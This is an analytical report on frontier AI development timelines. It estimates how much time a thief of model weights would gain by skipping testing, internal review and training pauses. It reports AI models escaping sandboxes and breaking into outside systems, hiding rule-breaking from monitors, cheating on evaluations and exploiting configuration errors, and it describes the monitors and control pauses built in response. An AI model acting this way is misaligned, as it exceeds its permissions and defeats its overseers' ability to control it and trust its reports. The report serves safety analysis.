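# How much time a thief of a frontier AI model would gain by skipping safety work

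## What a developer does before using and releasing a model, and what a thief could drop

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. For safety, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, trains it to act as intended, reviews the results and opens access in stages.

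A training run produces a file that someone could copy. A state, or a company backed by one, could then have a leading model without paying to develop it, and could build successors without the safety work that the original developer does. The time saved would depend on how much of that work actually delays the next model, and on what goes wrong when the thief skips it.

### One model generation, in order

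The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors, describes the usual stages of developing a model. The developer collects and cleans data, then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is hard to steer.

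The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Some scores are based on human preferences, and others on answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming. Training after pretraining has become a large source of ability. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from such techniques and from extra computing power when the model is used.

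Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developer intends and respect the limits on its authority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now applies its core alignment techniques across more stages of training. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, this work ran from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A thief who wanted to skip OpenAI's alignment training would therefore have to separate it from the rest of the training, rather than just leave out a final step.

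Safety evaluation also overlaps with training, because developers can test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that they typically commit to evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, covered the final checkpoint, two partly trained ones and a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, according to the company's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

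The developer then reviews the model internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) often starts weeks before release. Developers have recently added checks before it. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and restricted access at first before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Claude Mythos Preview more broadly as an agent internally, as IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out.

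Outside testers also attack the model. For Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated tools for such attacks. Last, the developer releases the model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and outside programmers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers had access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Developers sometimes decide against general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

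### Which delays reach the next model

People in the field call the burden of this work the alignment tax, or safety tax. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance in the term. For a race, it is useful to measure calendar days, compute and performance separately, because the work can greatly affect one and barely affect another.

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early ChatGPT period, defines a "time-to-deployment tax" as the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3. Later, with data and code to reuse, the company could produce "a pretty good model" within three months. Leike warns that this speedup may not last, since more capable models will need new techniques.

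The compute used for safety is easiest to see in monitoring, where automated systems check what a model does while it trains or works. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors, and chips used to monitor one model are unavailable for training another. Making a model safer can also make it worse at some tasks. Leike suggests measuring this loss in compute too. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the alignment tax is 100%.

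Leike measures the time until deployment, but a race to the next model has a different end point. In that race, a delay matters only if it falls on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the next model is finished.

Suppose a developer finishes model A on day 0. It then spends 60 days preparing data and code for model B and 90 days training B, which is finished on day 150. Also on day 0, a safety team begins a three-week test of A, on a few chips that nobody else needs. If the team had skipped the test, A's customers might have got the model three weeks earlier, but B would still have been finished on day 150.

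The answer changes if the people preparing B want to use A as a research assistant and company policy makes them wait for the test result. They then lose the help A would have given during those 21 days. If they work one and a half times as fast with A as with their older assistant, they lose seven days, finishing the preparation on day 47 instead of day 40. If the company halts B's training run for three weeks, B arrives three weeks late, unless the engineers can use the time for work they would have had to do anyway.

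All three cases have real counterparts. Staged release mostly resembles the first, and a gate before internal use resembles the second. The third came up in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It continued smaller runs, so even in this case it lost less research than the length of the delays suggests. Still, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

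### What the thief gets

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers set by training that give the strength of each connection. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a definition by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who single out weights because they embody so many expensive ingredients, including compute, processed training data and improvements in algorithms. In some cases a thief could run the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Weights are data, so a copy works as well as the original and the owner may not notice the theft.

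*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, calls access to the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. That seems right for using the model but too strong for building the next one, because weights do not come with the training code or the datasets. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that they reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. But a model that learned from its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets when prompted, and a thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

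The work the model itself can do may matter more than either. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes thieves who use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without needing a skilled human workforce. The paper links this to a level of autonomous research ability that it says AI may never reach.

A finished model already has its alignment training in the weights, so a thief saves no time by skipping that work. The thief also benefits from the victim's testing, because developers publish many of their test results when they release a model, and the faults that testers found and trainers fixed stay fixed in the copy. The copy lacks the safeguards that run outside the model, which stay on the victim's servers. OpenAI, for example, protects its models against cyber misuse with classifiers that screen traffic and with offline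 detection of abuse, in addition to the refusals it trains into the model. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious actors could remove the safeguards inside the weights by further training.

A thief who steals a finished model therefore starts saving time only when building its first successor. An early checkpoint has had less alignment training and comes with fewer test results, so the thief has more safety work to skip. But it also lacks much of the ability that later training would have added, which the thief would first have to develop.

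In one case, the gain could start at once. A thief who copies a model before its developer has cleared it for internal use could use it while the developer's own researchers wait. The head start would last as long as the clearance process, which would be about a day at Anthropic. OpenAI has added encryption and tighter access controls to Astra's checkpoints, which should make such an early theft harder.

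For a successor that the thief trains, the steps sort roughly as follows.

| Step | Could the thief drop it? | Does it hold up the next model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for ability | No | Yes |
| Alignment training | In part, since some of it also makes the model useful | Yes, where it shares the main training run |
| Monitoring and isolation of training runs | Yes | Yes, through the chips it occupies and the runs it stops |
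| Safety evaluation | Yes | Seldom, if it runs beside other work |
| Internal review | Yes | Only if training or internal use waits for it |
| Gate before internal use | Yes | Yes, by as much as the new model would have sped up research |
| Outside testing and staged release | Yes | Hardly, apart from the staff and chips it ties up |

The steps in the table that a thief could drop most easily are mostly those that delay the next model least. Monitoring and the internal gate are the exceptions, and both became much more demanding in 2026.

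### Which model a thief would want, and why it might be careless

Banerjee describes the post as hasty, with seven minutes of dictation and an hour of polishing, but it is a useful list of motives for stealing a model. Several look weak. A thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to the model, because the thief lacks the chips and scale to match the developer's prices. Another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, though Banerjee doubts they are worth much if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. Ideologues might publish the model, but a state would avoid doing so for fear of the diplomatic consequences. A misaligned model might even copy itself out. A more serious motive is to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons, but this has little to do with a race.

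Early access is the motive for theft that matters in a race. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is using an unreleased "GPT-8" internally and that it makes AI research five times as fast. A thief could then speed up its own research by the same factor, and a lagging country could overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks the theft may be worth less if the model doesn't speed up research in this way. The argument is reasonably sound, because anyone, including the developer's rivals, can rent a released model, but only those who have the file can use an unreleased one. However, the factor of five is an illustration, and a thief with far fewer chips than the developer could not run as many copies of the model.

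A thief might skip the safety work because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, such actors would not face the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that give frontier companies a reason to deploy their models safely. A foreign intelligence service, for example, has no customers to lose and would not file the reports that California requires. The legal constraints on companies have become more specific. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Developers also bind themselves to some extent. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies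 it compared.

Even without these outside pressures, a thief has a reason for care because it needs its own models to do what it asks. If a successor model cheats on its research tasks or breaks out of its test environment, the thief bears the loss. How thieves would weigh that against speed is guesswork for now. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, so there is no public record of what a thief does next.

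How much time a thief would gain therefore comes down to three quantities:

- The days saved per model generation. Only days on the critical path count, together with the days that freed compute or a more capable model would buy.
- What skipping the work costs the thief, in the same unit: research spoiled by models that cheat or sabotage it, training runs to repeat, and incidents to clean up.
- The research multiplier, or how many times faster AI research advances with AI assistance than with human researchers alone. It sets the worth of a day, since at a multiplier of five a day's wait costs as much progress as five days of unaided human research.

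## Public records of testing and review before release and before internal use

Developers and outside testers have published enough dates to estimate roughly how many days testing and review take. Most of the dates concern the wait before customers get a model. In a race, the wait before the company's own researchers get the model matters more, because they build the next one. Companies publish much less about that wait.

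### How long outside testers get

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times contrasted the six months of testing it said GPT-4 had received with the days, sometimes less than a week, that OpenAI was giving testers of its new model, o3. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. People involved also complained of too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests.

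Testing time probably fell less steeply than "six months to a few days" suggests. The six months seem to cover a whole programme of work, while the few days are what individual testers got. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) had early versions from the start of March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch in May. METR had at least two weeks with o3 itself.

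These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of published access periods up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries could be wrong. Most entries quote a METR report or a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. The table gives the clearest cases, with a rough count of weekdays added.

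| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented period | Weekdays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
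| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week | up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |

Testing periods have not shortened steadily. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with GPT-5 a year later, and the shortest period was for a 2026 model.

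All of these testing periods fall short of the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, which calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, another 2025 standard, uses the same number for substantially novel systems. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but METR had to share preliminary results after 22 calendar days. A company that followed the Code and began the 20 days only when the final model was ready would release about four weeks later than one that skipped outside testing.

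The public record is less detailed after April 2026. OpenAI describes the tests of GPT-5.6 before general availability as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, but does not say how long METR had access. METR could not reliably measure how long a task the model can handle, and more time might not have helped. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

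Testers complained again in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single access point with other testers, and its use is capped, so they can't test for all of the time they are given. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed this to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers are also short of money. A harder cybersecurity test needs software flaws that nobody has published yet, and a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

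### Whether the tests delay a release

The complaints imply a smaller gain for a thief, because the less time a developer spends on outside tests, the less time a thief can save by skipping them.

The release of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that skipping outside testing may save a thief no time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, got a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the right experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's testing therefore delayed the release by at most 12 days, and quite possibly not at all, since Anthropic had its own work to finish during that time.

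Developers also start slow tests early. Some of the slowest are uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack. Anthropic ran these trials and its expert red teaming on an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview because they take longer, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It then compared that snapshot with later ones on quick automated tests to check that their dangerous abilities were similar. For Mythos 5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic again used an earlier version for the slow tests but did not directly compare it with the final one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reserves the option to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

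The dates for Opus 5 also put a rough upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. Its training data extend into May 2026, so the model can't have been finished before then, and its system card is dated 24 July. Any training that remained after the last data came in, plus all of Anthropic's work on the finished model before release, therefore took at most twelve weeks, and testing was only part of that work.

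A thief would certainly save labour and computing power. The alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took "many hundreds of hours" of expert time. If that means 800 hours, it would occupy five people for a month. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (counted in units of Nvidia's older A100 chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any topic. A pretraining cluster of 100,000 such chips could do that much computing in about seven hours.

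Most of the jailbreak work guards against misuse by the public, whom a thief would not be serving. Even in this work, developers trade quality for speed. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone, with extra filters on Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. The company writes that it concentrated on making the filters hard to evade "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and left their precision for later, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

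### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Until early 2026, Anthropic had no separate hold before internal use. Staff could use a new snapshot as soon as tests run during training indicated it was ready, including for agentic use, in which the model carries out long tasks with software tools and limited supervision.

The company changed its practice for Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had grown so much during training that Anthropic worried about a misaligned model acting against it from inside its own systems. For 24 hours it kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. Those that Anthropic names are:

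- a large automated audit, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a second version of it with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities
- a measurement of how much it can work out in one pass, without writing down any reasoning
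- a replay of a week of real prompts from the company's own coding agents, under monitoring
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The checks found no sign of consistent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps in its work. Based on these results, the team recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

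Anthropic admits that the review missed the worst behaviour, including a few attempts to conceal rule-breaking, which emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. It says its automated auditor cannot easily simulate the very long working sessions in which the trouble arose, and that the small test group used the model for fewer kinds of work than it was used for later. It adds that reviewers had only a day, so they looked for the most blatant failures.

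The fourth reason is that some faults are rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code sessions. If the chance per transcript is p, the chance of seeing at least one case in n transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, 300,000 transcripts give a 26% chance, and it takes about three million to reach 95%. The full assessment took weeks and generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Tests aimed at a particular fault can make it appear much more often, so the true odds were better than this, but a few more days of the same checks would probably not have been enough. Wide use by staff produces transcripts much faster, and the company gets its research done at the same time.

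The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) similarly recommends that developers rely less on testing before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If developers follow that advice, they will do more of the safety work while the model is already in use, when it causes less delay.

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Assuming the model at most doubled the pace of research, Anthropic lost at most half a day of progress in the 24 hours without it. The real loss was smaller, since researchers still had Claude Opus 4.6 and could do other work. A thief would gain little by saving half a day per model generation.

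Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and has promised to repeat it for future models. It plans to rehearse the review on an even earlier snapshot and run more tests inside the agent software its staff use. Rehearsing improves the review without lengthening the hold, because researchers are not yet waiting for the earlier snapshot.

### From internal use to release

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as widely deployed inside the company for research and development, model training and security work, with and without frequent human involvement. So the people working on the next model had access to this one while it was being prepared for release.

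Anthropic used some of the 42 days to improve the model. Staff received an early version in February, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times after seeing how that version behaved. Anthropic found some of its most effective training measures in this period. A thief who wanted a model as reliable as the final Mythos Preview would have had to do similar work.

Anthropic also shared earlier versions with some external pilot users before the six weeks were over, and the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* collects evidence that the launch partners had access well before 7 April.

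The public waited longer because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. The company did so because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. General access to a model of this class came with Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after staff had started using Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had finished a somewhat stronger successor, which its staff had also used extensively, so the wait evidently did not stop the company from building the next model. The wait may have cost revenue, which pays for chips, but a thief without customers would not gain that revenue by skipping it.

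If Anthropic had made its researchers wait for the model until customers got it, a 42-day wait would have set their work back by up to 21 days, and a 105-day wait by up to seven and a half weeks, assuming the model at most doubles the pace of research. A strict rule against internal use before release would therefore give a thief a real advantage, which would grow as models became more useful for research.

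Based on these dates, a theft in mid-March would have put the thief weeks ahead of the public and most rivals, but not ahead of Anthropic. In June, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the biological abilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

Some models may never reach customers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intends to use only internally. Such a model has no release to delay, so safety work could delay its use only by lengthening training or restricting internal use.

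### When a company takes a model back from its staff

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was trying out a model built to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had opened the model only to limited, monitored internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered, including breaking out of a restricted environment, and OpenAI paused access.

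Before restoring it, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further, partly so that it would retain its instructions over long sessions. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of evaluating one action at a time, and that can stop the work and alert the user. It made the sessions easier for users to inspect. Finally, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

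OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted. According to its 20 July post, the geometry result was announced about two months before the post, and the model returned "several weeks" before it. If the pause began after the announcement, and "several" means at least three, it lasted less than six weeks, and possibly much less.

A company that went six weeks without a model that makes research twice as fast would lose three weeks of progress, but only if all of its research depended on that model. This one was open to limited use, so the loss to OpenAI as a whole was presumably a small part of that. A thief would not have saved all of that time either, because it would also want to fix an assistant that forgets its instructions halfway through a long task. A thief could more easily do without the monitor. OpenAI's first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted work unnecessarily,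 and the company has been tuning it since.

The episode matters more as a sign that delays may shift from before public release to before internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. For this reason, some evaluators want outside testing during training. OpenAI made a related point when it slowed its work on Astra, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. If checks move from the weeks before release to the weeks before internal use, or into training itself, they will hold up development. A thief who skipped them could then gain more time, even if the total number of testing days stayed the same.

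### Gaps in the records

The length of time testers have access to a model is an imperfect measure of how much testing delays its release. Testers who get a model a week before launch may not have a full week to test it, as miclchen warns. Some testing also takes place after launch, when it cannot delay the release. Red teaming of GPT-4o continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the release, and OpenAI kept testing the safeguards of GPT-5.6 during its preview. Only the developer knows whether it would have released a model earlier without the tests.

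The compilation is missing many cases because it leaves out every model whose developer or tester published no duration, and a company has little reason to publish an embarrassingly short one. The only entry for Google DeepMind is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, with "a number of weeks". Confidentiality agreements also limit what testers can publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

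Published starting dates for internal use are even rarer, though Anthropic gave the exact day for Mythos Preview. More such information may come, because Anthropic has announced a regular process, separate from its system cards, for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. The company has also set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, to be met before they start, which could lengthen the preparation for a test even if the test itself takes no longer.

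Testers often get an older version of the model than the one released. METR, for example, tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of final models was bad practice, while OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. The difference was large for Mythos Preview, and all of the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Testing an earlier version makes the results a weaker guide to the released model's safety. It also delays release by fewer days than the test lasts, because the test runs alongside training.

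### The ranges

With these reservations, the records support the following estimates for a developer in 2025 or 2026. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the cases above and on the assumption that research assistance at most doubles the speed of the work.

| Kind of wait | Length on record | Delay to the next model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing before release | 3 working days to about 4 weeks | Close to none |
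| First internal use to limited release | 42 days for Mythos Preview, less for some partners | Close to none |
| First internal use to general release | 105 days, counting Fable 5 as the general version | Close to none |
| Planned hold before internal use | None at Anthropic before 2026, then 24 hours | Less than half a day |
| Withdrawal of a model from internal use | Unpublished; perhaps up to 6 weeks at OpenAI | Probably a few days, three weeks at the very most |

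In an ordinary generation, a thief who skipped all testing and review would finish the next model less than a day earlier, plus any time the freed staff and chips could save. In a generation where the developer has to withdraw a model from its own staff, the thief might gain several days, if the same faults did not ruin the thief's own work. The six-month figure for GPT-4 does not belong in this range because at that time a model could do little of its developer's research.

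## Training stoppages and delayed releases in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models because AI agents had got around the controls on their test environments. Anthropic also halted some training and later postponed the pretraining of its next model. These stoppages are the closest thing on record to a direct measurement of how much time a developer loses to safety, because a halted training run usually delays the model it was meant to produce and the companies have published some of the dates.

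### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the break-in.

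OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then checked the remaining workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, although the company had already temporarily withdrawn its long-horizon model from staff in the spring.

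On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have a "Critical" level of cyber capability. It slowed work on the model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. Astra and all cyber-related work now had to meet OpenAI's strictest security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The first customers got Astra on 3 September.

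Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had already found that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests.

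Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes OpenAI's second pause, in September. An internal research model was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and someone had to cancel the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It does not plan to resume training the model involved.

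OpenAI's pause in training began on 20 September, by the company's own count. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, put the resumption of training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Diario TI also gives 20 September and refers to a report that OpenAI published five days later. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which is probably a typing error for the 20th, since a pause from 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

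The table lists these stoppages and the later ones.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What stopped or had to wait | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 10 to 38 days, depending on when it would have started |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI | Release of Astra, from the first warning to the first customers | 27 days |
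| Disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
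| Announced on 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build more capable ones | 14 days per model |
| Reported on 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal deployment of one | Unpublished |

### Why the late releases count for little

OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so the 27 days do not measure a delay against a plan. The model might have come out a few days after 7 August or several weeks later. The delay is clearer for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still named it as a model the company was holding back, so it was at least 18 days late by then.

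As with Mythos Preview, a late release sets the developer back more in the market than in research. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its "commercial lead". A lead in what customers can buy is of no use to a thief, so the count below leaves out delayed releases.

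### How many days of training OpenAI lost

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. This is the low figure, but the true one could be lower still if the September pause widened gradually. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* dates the decision to halt training to Friday 25 September, so OpenAI may have started counting when it cancelled the offending run, then stopped the other runs five days later. In that case, most frontier training lost only 20 days.

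The high figure of 49 days comes from the largest run. OpenAI has not said when that run would have begun. By 28 August it had lost 38 days if it was ready on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, or 10 days if it was ready only on 18 August, when OpenAI disclosed the hold. The high figure adds the 11 days in September to the 38 days, which already include the two-week pause.

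OpenAI therefore lost 25 to 49 days of its most advanced training in the 72 days from 21 July to 1 October, or about a third to two thirds of the period.

The stoppages probably delayed the next model by less time than they lasted. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the long hold and used them to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards, so the large run may have gone better once it started. Some Astra training met the new rules and continued. OpenAI mentions stopping only reinforcement learning in the summer, so pretraining presumably continued too.

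But the pauses also caused delays that are not included in the count. Engineers rebuilding the research clusters could not work on new models. Some workloads stayed on hold after the main pauses ended, and the new monitoring uses chips even when nothing is paused. In September, researchers also lost the use of the frontier models. If those models doubled the pace of research, 11 days without them would have set research back five and a half days, even if training had continued.

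If the work that continued during the pauses produced about half of OpenAI's normal progress, the pauses delayed its next model by roughly 12 to 25 days. That fraction is a guess, because OpenAI has published nothing that would allow a better estimate.

### Anthropic's six weeks without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November had a different cause. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

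Outsiders can't check this because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, as techtrenches.dev points out. The blog's author still believes there was some delay, because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October mentions one of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A commenter called Archimedes, writing under StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggests that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and need the chips for their later training. In that case the pause would be an ordinary gap between two runs. The timing doesn't rule this out, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement and so its product line had not stalled.

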